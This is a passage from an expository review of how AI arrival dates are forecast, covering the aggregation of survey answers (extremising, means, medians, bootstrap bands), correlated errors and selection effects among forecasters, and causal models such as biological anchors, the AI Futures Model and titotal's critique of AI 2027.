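which raises the odds to the power *a*. An exponent above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. In the example of the three people at 70%, the right exponent is 3. If all three had seen the same evidence, it would be 1, so the correct amount of extremising depends on how much the respondents' information overlaps.

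Baron and colleagues give two reasons for extremising. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best estimate is 99%, a forecaster's random error can raise her answer by at most one percentage point but lower it by dozens, so errors pull the mean toward 50%. This has little effect on the median. Second, sensible forecasters know they are missing information and keep their estimates closer to 50%, which affects the median as well. Their caution multiplies each person's log odds by some fraction *c*, and raising the odds to the power 1/*c* reverses this.

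Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 yes-or-no questions about international events, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened, so lower is better. For the mean forecast of people who rated themselves relatively expert, the best exponent was 2.43, which improved the score from 0.187 to 0.148. The best exponent for the less expert group was 3.08. The best exponents for the median were smaller, 1.78 and 2.34, as the theory predicts. They chose the exponents using the same questions they scored, which slightly overstates the improvement. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) develops a related method with one adjustable parameter, using data from over 1,300 experts. The method works on log odds from the start, which amounts to extremising the geometric mean of odds,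 and in Baron and colleagues' application it seemed to do slightly better than extremising the mean.

Applied to a forecast of AI dates, the formula leaves the median year unchanged, because 50% stays at 50%, and narrows the distribution around it. With an exponent of 2.43, AI Impacts' 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 would fall to about 0.5%. That is a drastic change to base on an exponent taken from questions about elections and resignations. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* also questions whether probabilities should be pushed away from one half. For dates, one half seems arbitrary, because whether an average falls above or below 50% depends on which year the analyst asks about.

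Baron and colleagues later found cases where extremising was the wrong correction and the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* chooses the exponent using a theoretical result by Neyman. This method performed well on data from the forecasting site Metaculus, although the post's author concedes that the theory does not clearly apply. Checking an exponent still requires questions whose answers are known, and there are none for HLMI.

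### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey

Adamczewski tried these rules on the AI Impacts data and found that most of them failed. The mean of years failed on very late answers, and the geometric mean of odds failed on answers of 0% and 100%. A single 0% makes the product of the odds zero, so the pooled probability is 0% whatever everyone else said. A single 100% forces it to 100%, and with one of each the result is undefined. Such answers are common. The median respondent in the fixed-years framing gave FAOL a 0% chance within ten years. Many fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to those values.

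An analyst can still use the geometric mean by capping the answers, for example by treating those below 1% as 1% and those above 99% as 99%. But the result depends heavily on the cap. Adamczewski found that AI Impacts' mean of probabilities roughly matches a geometric mean of odds with caps near 10% and 90%. Those caps are severe, given that the survey asked half its respondents for the years when their probability would reach 10% and 90%.

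That left the mean of probabilities and the median. The table shows results from the original method and from Adamczewski's preferred one, which also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

| Event | Curve for each person | Combining rule | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Gamma | Mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Gamma | Mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
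| HLMI and FAOL merged | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 figure for FAOL is Adamczewski's recalculation; AI Impacts published 2116. The merged median of 2073 is 26 years later than the famous 2047, mostly because it counts the FAOL answers. The combining rule contributed less, since the new method gave 50% years very similar to the old ones when Adamczewski kept HLMI and FAOL separate.

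The combining rule mainly affects the width of the forecast. For each event that Adamczewski plotted, the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so the median gives a narrower distribution. For FAOL, for example, a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, but a minority give high ones, which pulls the mean well above the median. By 2500 most are nearly certain that FAOL will have happened, but a sizeable minority still give it little chance, which holds the mean down. If a fifth of respondents stay near 0%, the mean can't rise much above 80% even when everyone else is certain. This is why a forecast can reach 50% in 2110 but take another seven centuries to reach 80%.

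For the years in between, 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents puts the probability of FAOL near 0% and another puts it near 100%. The mean is close to 50%, which almost nobody believes. The median isn't much better, because it falls in the larger group, and a few people changing their answers could move it from a low probability to a high one. Opinion on HLMI is also lopsided but never splits this sharply.

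Adamczewski has moderate confidence in merging the two events but "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose the median only because it gives the same answer whether the forecasts are combined vertically or horizontally. So 2047 and 2073 come from different but equally defensible sets of choices. Adamczewski advises giving two points on the curve, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of a single median year.

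### Error bars and disagreement

The thin shaded band around the combined curve in AI Impacts' charts is a 95% bootstrap interval, which readers could mistake for the range of expert opinion. To calculate one, analysts draw a new sample of the same size from the respondents, allowing repeats, and recompute the mean curve. They do this many times and shade the range that holds 95% of the results. The band shows how much the mean might have differed if the survey had reached other researchers of the same kind.

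A larger sample narrows this band even if respondents disagree just as much. Suppose their probabilities for some year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. With 1,714 people, the 95% interval for the mean extends about 1.7 points either side. With four times as many people, it would be half as wide, but the individual answers would be just as scattered. Grace and colleagues warn that the 2023 band is narrower than the 2022 band because the sample was larger, and that respondents' predictions did not converge.

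The spread of opinion is very wide by comparison. When Adamczewski plotted the range that contains 95% of individual curves, it covered almost the entire chart. In the merged data, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. Adamczewski therefore replaced the bootstrap band with shading over the middle half of individual curves, and is more confident in this change than in any of the others.

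Disagreement between people is also different from the uncertainty that each person has about her own forecast. The linear pool contains both, and its variance splits exactly:

variance of the pool = average of individual variances + variance of individual means

For the two forecasters centered on 2035 and 2065, their own uncertainty contributes 9 to the variance and their disagreement contributes 225, so nearly all the spread comes from disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made the same calculation for the experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. Across all the questions where panelists could express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from individual uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between panelists.

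### How the panel and the forecasting site combine answers

LEAP usually asks each panelist for three values that she thinks the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, respectively, of falling below. For its headline figures, the institute takes the median of each value across panelists. When it reports that "the median expert gives a 25% chance" of something, it is using the median of the 25% answers, which may come from a different person than the median of the 50% answers.

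Ranges that LEAP calculates this way leave out most of the disagreement among experts. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answer was 18%, and a typical expert's range from the 25th to the 75th percentile was 9% to 28%. The researchers also fitted a curve to each panelist's answers and pooled the curves by averaging their probabilities. The same range in the pooled distribution was wider, from 7.3% to 34.6%. They caution that pooling calibrated forecasts this way does not give a calibrated result.

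The same applies to LEAP's AGI dates. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. If those dates are medians of individual answers, as LEAP's usual method implies, the 26 years between them reflect a typical panelist's own uncertainty. If disagreement between panelists accounts for half the variance, as it does on LEAP's questions overall, the gap in the pooled distribution would be about 1.4 times as wide, or roughly 37 years.

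LEAP reports means instead of its usual medians when panelists divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians may not add up to 100%. For example, if three people divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each scenario is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%.

Metaculus uses a median weighted by recency, which keeps only each user's latest forecast and gives newer forecasts more weight. The site's figure can therefore respond to news faster than an unweighted median would, but the roughly 1,800 people who have forecast on the main AGI question don't count equally. The figure can also move when nobody has changed their mind. In the site's example, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the combined forecast is 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, the combined forecast drops to 50%.

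Until November 2024, Metaculus also ran a more elaborate rule, the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted users by past accuracy. *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* says the rule also extremised the result, pushing probabilities closer to 0 or 1. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the recency-weighted median.

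## When a larger crowd knows more, and when it does not

All the rules for combining answers assume that a group's forecast is worth more than one member's. For the plain mean, an identity makes this true in a limited sense. If several people guess a quantity whose true value is T, then

(mean guess − T)² = average of (guess − T)² − variance of the guesses

The squared error of a crowd's mean guess equals the average squared error of its members' guesses minus the variance of those guesses. Suppose three people guess that an AI milestone will arrive in 2030, 2045 and 2100, and it arrives in 2032. They are wrong by 2, 13 and 68 years, so their average squared error is 1,599. The mean guess is 2058, and the variance is 906. Subtracting the variance from the average squared error leaves 693, which is the square of the mean's error of 26.3 years.

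A variance can't be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. This guarantee is weak, since in the example the mean is 26 years late and two of the three people did better. A wider spread of guesses doesn't by itself make the mean more accurate. If the third person had said 2150, the variance would have tripled to 2,850, but the mean would have been 43 years late instead of 26. As Siqueira Neto and Fontanari point out in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022), nobody can change the variance while holding the individual errors fixed.

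The identity also holds for averaged probabilities, which AI Impacts uses. If an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score of the mean probability is the members' average Brier score minus the variance of their probabilities.

How much averaging improves forecasts depends on the subject. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari analyzed 15,455 forecasting contests from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional economists, with about 35 forecasters in each. The mean forecast missed by 20% on average, compared with about 22% for a randomly chosen economist and 31% for a standard statistical method. The winners missed by 15%, but nobody knows in advance who will win. The mean beat most participants in only 67% of the contests and beat all of them in 1.5%. The researchers suspect that crowds have a reputation for uncanny accuracy because people remember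 successes, such as the fairgoers whose guesses of an ox's weight averaged out almost exactly right in Francis Galton's 1907 report, and forget the crowds that missed.

### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but does not remove errors that people share. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) gives the example of asking everyone in France to estimate India's gross domestic product. The average would probably be far off, despite the number of people answering.

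Suppose each forecaster's error about an AI date has a shared part with a standard deviation of 15 years and a personal part with a standard deviation of 20 years. One person's typical error is then 25 years, the square root of 15² + 20². Averaging ten people cuts the personal part to about 6 years and the total to about 16. Averaging 2,778 people, the number who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey, cuts the personal part to less than five months, but the total is still 15 years.

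The correlation between any two of these forecasters' errors is the shared part's portion of the variance, 225/625 or 0.36. More generally, if everyone's errors are equally large and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the mean of *n* people is as accurate as the mean of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent people. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler, whose 1985 paper *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* showed that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, a limit that *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives.

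| People asked | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 2,778 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the survey's 2,778 respondents carry about as much information as 3.3 independent researchers, hardly more than the first ten respondents alone. With a correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much as 10. Finding people who make different mistakes therefore helps a large survey more than adding people does. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* likewise argues that when judgments in a large crowd are heavily correlated, most of them fall on the same side of the truth and can't offset each other.

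Nobody knows the correlation for AI timelines. Measuring it would require comparing the same people's errors on many similar questions with known answers, and transformative AI will arrive only once. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations between judges in other fields of 0.60 for *Time* magazine staff forecasting page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. A correlation of 0.3 is low by comparison, but the formula uses the correlation of judges' errors, and judges may also agree because they are right.

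The formula also assumes that the shared error is equally likely to make estimates too early or too late. If a whole profession tends to err in one direction, its average estimate is also biased, and surveying more of its members does not remove that bias.

The AI Impacts data show at least one shared error. The fixed-probabilities framing produced even odds of HLMI in 17 years, and the fixed-years framing produced even odds in 34. At least one of these answers is wrong by eight and a half years or more, and surveying ten times as many respondents would not remove that error.

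Most shared error doesn't show up this way. The spread of answers to a single question wording shows how much people's individual errors differ, but it would be the same if every answer were another 15 years too late. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared expert panels' estimates with what happened and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Larger panels did better on a test of statistical accuracy but worse on average percentage error.

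### Why AI forecasters may err together

Broomell and Budescu model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available pieces of evidence, plus noise. They find that the correlation between two experts' opinions depends above all on how correlated the evidence is. If two experts each use a different piece of evidence and there is no noise, a correlation of 0.8 between the two pieces produces a correlation of 0.8 between their opinions. In AI, benchmark scores, product launches and investment have risen together, so a researcher who watches benchmarks and an investor who watches spending can make the same mistake without sharing any information. In practice they share a lot, since they read the same papers and news.

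Forecasters also see each other's predictions. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues which found that group members' predictions become more correlated when they can see other people's, and that the group can then do worse. Metaculus publishes its running aggregate. AI Impacts links to its past surveys in the invitation, so a respondent can look up the last median before giving her own estimate. Moving toward that median may well improve her forecast, but it also counts old opinions as new ones in the next average.

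Comparisons between sources have the same problem, because survey respondents can read about the models, and prediction market users can read about both the models and the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the three sources independent and argues that the shift toward earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in all of them. Their agreement is still evidence, but it is probably worth less than three separate confirmations.

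Professional interest can bias a whole group's forecasts in the same direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organization, notes that leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of systems but also want to promote their work and raise money. Their companies' heavy spending doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the firms investing most are often those predicting the earliest dates, so the forecasts and the spending reinforce each other. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of forecasts on the LEAP panel fell far short of such leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The difference in dates alone can't show whether the panel lacks information that insiders have or the insiders have a bias that the panel doesn't share.

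Some shared errors may come from habits of thought. The same review of forecasting methods describes a "moving horizon", a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever the question is asked, but this finding comes from a small set of old predictions. The AI Impacts series fits the pattern poorly, since the estimated wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

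### Who answers and who is left out

A survey can also be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The evidence suggests that this problem is small for the AI Impacts survey. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see only the first three pages. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Women responded less often than men, but they make up only about a tenth of the population surveyed, which limits the effect on the overall results.

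The most common suspicion is that people worried about AI risk are more likely to answer the survey. Katja Grace thinks they probably are, but that there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole group.

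That check concerns risk, but the 10.3% ceiling also limits the effect on dates. If all of the 10.3% were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, removing them would lower the average chance from 50% to 44%. The real effect must be smaller, because few people are certain.

Some researchers refuse to take part because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll that Grace mentions suggests they could be about 10% of non-respondents. If those people gave HLMI by 2047 a 20% chance and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the figure for the whole profession would fall by less than three percentage points. Sandkühler and colleagues found that authors from the four venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to authors from the original two, so the wider invitation list probably explains little of the thirteen-year fall in that year's forecast.

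So 2047 looks like a fair summary of what researchers at leading venues thought in 2023, given the survey's questions and its rule for combining the answers. A higher response rate would not show whether those researchers were right.

Other sources have a harder selection problem, because a person's view about AI can determine whether she joins the group. 80,000 Hours writes that Metaculus forecasts seem to come from people unusually interested in AI. A reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* goes further, arguing that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to see AI safety as pressing, and so less likely to become leaders in the field. It adds that those who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". The sample would therefore lean toward early dates even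 if every safety leader answered.

The number of safety leaders who expect AGI soon is weak evidence for an early date, because that expectation helped bring them into the group. This selection doesn't prove the group wrong, since some members may have joined because they studied the evidence early and understood it well.

### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

AI researchers know how AI systems work and which problems have proved hard to solve, while superforecasters have shown that they can turn scattered information into accurate probabilities. Sandkühler and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect progress. 80,000 Hours notes that a specialist in one kind of algorithm is not necessarily good at judging trends across the field.

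Many superforecasters know less about AI than AI experts do, and their forecasting skill may not carry over to dates decades away. They developed that skill on questions where they soon learned whether they were right. They can't get such quick feedback on a question about 2050, and the answer may depend on events with no close precedent.

Skilled forecasters who also know AI well would be the natural group to trust, and Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, comes close. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2023 its members gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. Under the same definition, the superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave it a 25% chance by 2048. Knowledge of AI may explain part of the gap, but ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and in 2022 Samotsvety had also expected AGI considerably later.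 Its members are also more likely than other superforecasters to have joined because they think AI is important, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the gap reflects their knowledge or this selection effect.

### Why discussion did not produce agreement

The 2022 tournament, in which AI dates were only a side question, tested whether experts and superforecasters could learn from each other. The organizers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger (2023) reports that participants exchanged millions of words and thousands of forecasts, yet their beliefs hardly converged. They disagreed most about the risks from AI.

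Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either group. If the groups had differed only in what they knew, sharing it should have brought them closer. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. Two other results fit this explanation. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

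The explanation doesn't show which side was mistaken, since superforecasters can also look for evidence that confirms their views. Early results didn't settle it either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions. In spring 2023 the institute brought together a smaller group, with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, to find out what drove the disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

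LEAP found a much smaller gap in spring 2026, on different questions. The experts' conditional median for AGI was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of a technology of the century, and a 24% chance that it would reach the next level, alongside agriculture. The superforecasters gave 34% and 23%. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028.

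These results don't show that the tournament's dispute is over, because people can agree about when AGI will arrive and still disagree about whether it will kill everyone. The tournament also had a different mix of experts, many of whom specialized in catastrophic risks.

Within LEAP, however, the groups did converge somewhat. Among people who answered the impact question both times, the gap between the groups' mean forecasts roughly halved, mainly because superforecasters raised theirs. In 2025, the most common view among superforecasters, held by 38%, was that AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade". By 2026, the most common choice was "technology of the century", with 43%. Nine months of AI news may have changed their minds, which debate had failed to do in 2022.

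The Forecasting Research Institute posts the results of each wave, so panelists may also have moved toward each other's answers. If so, the two groups' agreement would be weaker evidence than it appears. The institute could measure this effect by showing the previous medians to a random half of the panel just before asking the question again.

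## What a causal model of AI progress is and how it produces a date

A forecaster who uses a causal model derives her date from written assumptions that anyone can inspect and change, whereas AI Impacts' respondents and LEAP's panelists can give a date without explaining how they reached it.

### One question answered in three ways

The researcher Tom Davidson estimated when transformative AI will arrive by using a reference class, a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar and whose frequencies supply a starting probability. The research group Epoch AI summarizes his method in a review of timeline forecasts. Davidson treated AI research since 1956 as a series of failed attempts. The simplest formula for such a series, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. If each year counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures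 by 2020. The chance of success in the following year was therefore 1 in 66, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% in 2085. But Laplace's rule also gives the first attempt a 50% chance, which is far too high for AI. Davidson used a lower starting chance, which puts the median arrival date after 2100.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve forward without modeling what causes it. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, applies this method to revenue. Frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters give this extrapolation some weight but admit that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off.

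Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used a causal model. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, then worked out when a developer could afford that much. Her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was 2052.

If spending on computing power stopped growing tomorrow, Laplace's rule with one attempt per year would still give 2085. The revenue curve would still reach $100 trillion in 2031, at least until new revenue figures fell below it. Cotra's model would immediately give a specific later date. Davidson also tried versions of Laplace's rule that count research inputs instead of calendar years, so slower growth in those inputs delays the date, but these versions don't explain how the inputs make AI more capable.

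### Biological anchors

Cotra's model finds the first year in which

spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ training requirement

The training requirement was the most uncertain part. Cotra used several biological quantities as anchors, including the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and the computation evolution performed to produce the brain. The low end of the lifetime estimate was about 10^24 operations, and the evolution estimate went up to about 10^52. Cotra weighted these anchors to get a distribution over requirements. For the other side of the inequality, Cotra used economic trends to estimate how much developers would be willing to spend on one training run, how fast computation would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

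In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and had become more confident that scaling up deep learning would be enough.

Because the model has separate inputs, people could later check each one. The blogger Scott Alexander did so in a retrospective, which a reader quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation but badly wrong on algorithms. Cotra had assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% a year, largely based on one paper about a single image-recognition task, but the real rate was about 200%. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 14, while 200% multiplies it by 59,000.

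Cotra's model also left out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes it. The model divides research into many tasks and estimates how much effective computation it would take to automate a given share of them. Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project says the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures for computing power and algorithms.

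### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, has the same feedback but estimates the requirement from AI systems' measured performance instead of from the brain. Its central quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by software efficiency. A developer that triples its training computation and doubles its software efficiency has six times the effective compute.

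The main output is the arrival date of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The calculation runs in a loop:

1. The forecaster enters projections of a leading company's human workforce and computing power.
2. The model adds the work of AI coders to that of human coders. It combines the total with computing power for experiments and with "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, to get the company's research output.
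3. Research output raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns as good ideas get harder to find.
4. Software efficiency times training computation gives the new effective compute. AI with more effective compute codes better and has better research taste, which raises the research output in step 2.

The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute crosses a threshold. The forecasters run the loop many times with parameter values drawn at random from ranges they consider plausible, and the spread of arrival dates is their probability distribution. After the Automated Coder, the model continues to a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers' taste, and then to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameter values have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses.

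A smaller model makes the feedback easier to see. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. METR is an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Kwa's two equations are

S′ = [L / (1 − f)]^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · [log(C·S) − log E])

Here S is software efficiency, S′ is its rate of increase, L is human labor, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and computing power contribute, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and v sets how quickly f rises as effective compute grows.

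When AI does a share f of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so the labor on each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). If f goes from 50% to 90%, that factor goes from 2 to 10. With α at about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's range, software efficiency then grows about 1.4 times as fast as before, rather than five times, because extra labor has diminishing returns and experiments still need computing power. The faster growth raises S, which raises f, and the cycle repeats.

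Kwa's median for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, assuming that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. The date depends most on β and v. Kwa thinks both would have to be unfavorable to delay it past 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But Kwa puts little weight on the exact date, because the parameter values are educated guesses from about 15 hours of work.

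### Where to put the threshold

The AI Futures forecasters originally set the Automated Coder threshold using METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They estimated how the horizon grows with effective compute, guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and set the threshold at the effective compute where the horizon would reach that length. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described "huge weaknesses" in this method. Nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the growth curve.

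The forecasters therefore added two alternatives in August. Their favorite is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In its simplest form, the method needs three numbers:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median value, adds less than four months.

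Present uplift matters more, and the evidence about it conflicts. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found an average of 4, but employees may well exaggerate. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a present uplift of 4 gives a date of September 2027, and 1.2 gives May 2029.

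The other alternative relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much such a company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, but it also depends on things other than ability, such as how much computing power a company uses for serving customers rather than for research.

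Each forecaster weights the three methods and combines the results. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave "basically the same answer, independently" and became slightly more confident. The agreement probably deserves less weight than he gave it, because he guessed the parameters for every method and the same projection of effective compute converts each threshold into a date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

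### Extrapolating the time horizon

A simple extrapolation of the time horizon shows how much the predicted date depends on the threshold and the shape of the curve. The latest measured 80% time horizon, from May 2026, was 3.1 hours. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, the horizon must grow by a factor of 645, or about 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes about three years, until mid-2029. At seven months, it takes 5.4 years, until autumn 2031.

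The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds that AI Futures forecasters have used. In its last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Every 4 months | Every 7 months | From 4 months, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours (1.5 working months) | 6.3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 years | 1.6 years |
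| 2,000 hours (1 working year) | 9.3 | 3.1 years | 5.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 6,000 hours (3 working years) | 10.9 | 3.6 years | 6.4 years | 2.3 years |
| 20,000 hours (10 working years) | 12.7 | 4.2 years | 7.4 years | 2.5 years |

Raising the threshold 80-fold, from 250 to 20,000 hours, delays the date by two to four years if the doubling time stays constant, and by less than a year if each doubling takes less time than the last.

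METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, based on models since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* reports about 3.5 months for recent models but also plots a scenario in which growth falls back to the old rate by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by comparing how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. In *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, the curve that best fits METR's data consists of straight lines on a logarithmic scale with a break between them. This suggests that growth switched to a faster steady rate, rather than that doubling times keep getting shorter.

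The argument that each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last is mainly theoretical. The AI Futures forecasters expect that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make the horizon infinite, and doubling at a steady rate would never reach that point. But this doesn't show when the doublings will start to speed up, or that they will do so gradually. Kokotajlo accepts that the change could be a sudden jump, and in December 2025 he leaned against reading the recent speedup as an early sign of it. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning could explain that.

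Unlike this table, the full model ties the horizon to effective compute rather than the calendar, so slower growth in computing power delays the date and help from AI brings it forward. The date still depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. In December 2025, switching from shrinking to steady doublings while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings moved the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. Kwa calculated that changing only the parameter for how difficulty changes from one doubling to the next could move it from 2028 to 2049, and so left time horizons out of the simpler model.

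### titotal's critique and the revised model

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* with an earlier timeline model, which estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's code. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) argues that the model's basic structure is questionable and that it had been checked very little against data.

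The main target was the shrinking-doublings curve, to which each forecaster gave about a 40% chance. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T₀ · [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

As n grows, this approaches T₀/α and never exceeds it. The AI 2027 model started with a doubling time of 4.5 months and an α of 0.1, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon and the required horizon do not affect that limit. A Reddit user tested this by starting the simulation from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

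titotal grants that someone could defend the curve as an approximation over a short period, even though it reaches an infinite horizon. But titotal objects that many different curves grow faster than an exponential, and that no good reason was given for choosing this one. Every simulation also used exactly 10%, although few parameters affected the result more. One argument for the curve was that companies had been releasing models sooner after finishing them. titotal showed that this would make progress look faster than it was, and Eli Lifland, who helped create the model, agreed to remove the argument.

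Lifland also added uncertainty to the 10% figure. More broadly, Lifland argued that the model was still the least bad one available and that publishing a flawed model lets other people find the flaws. *The practical value of flawed models* takes a similar view, although its author distrusted the curve enough to give it a probability of about zero when running the code. thezvi replied in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that in several places titotal demanded too close a match with past data.

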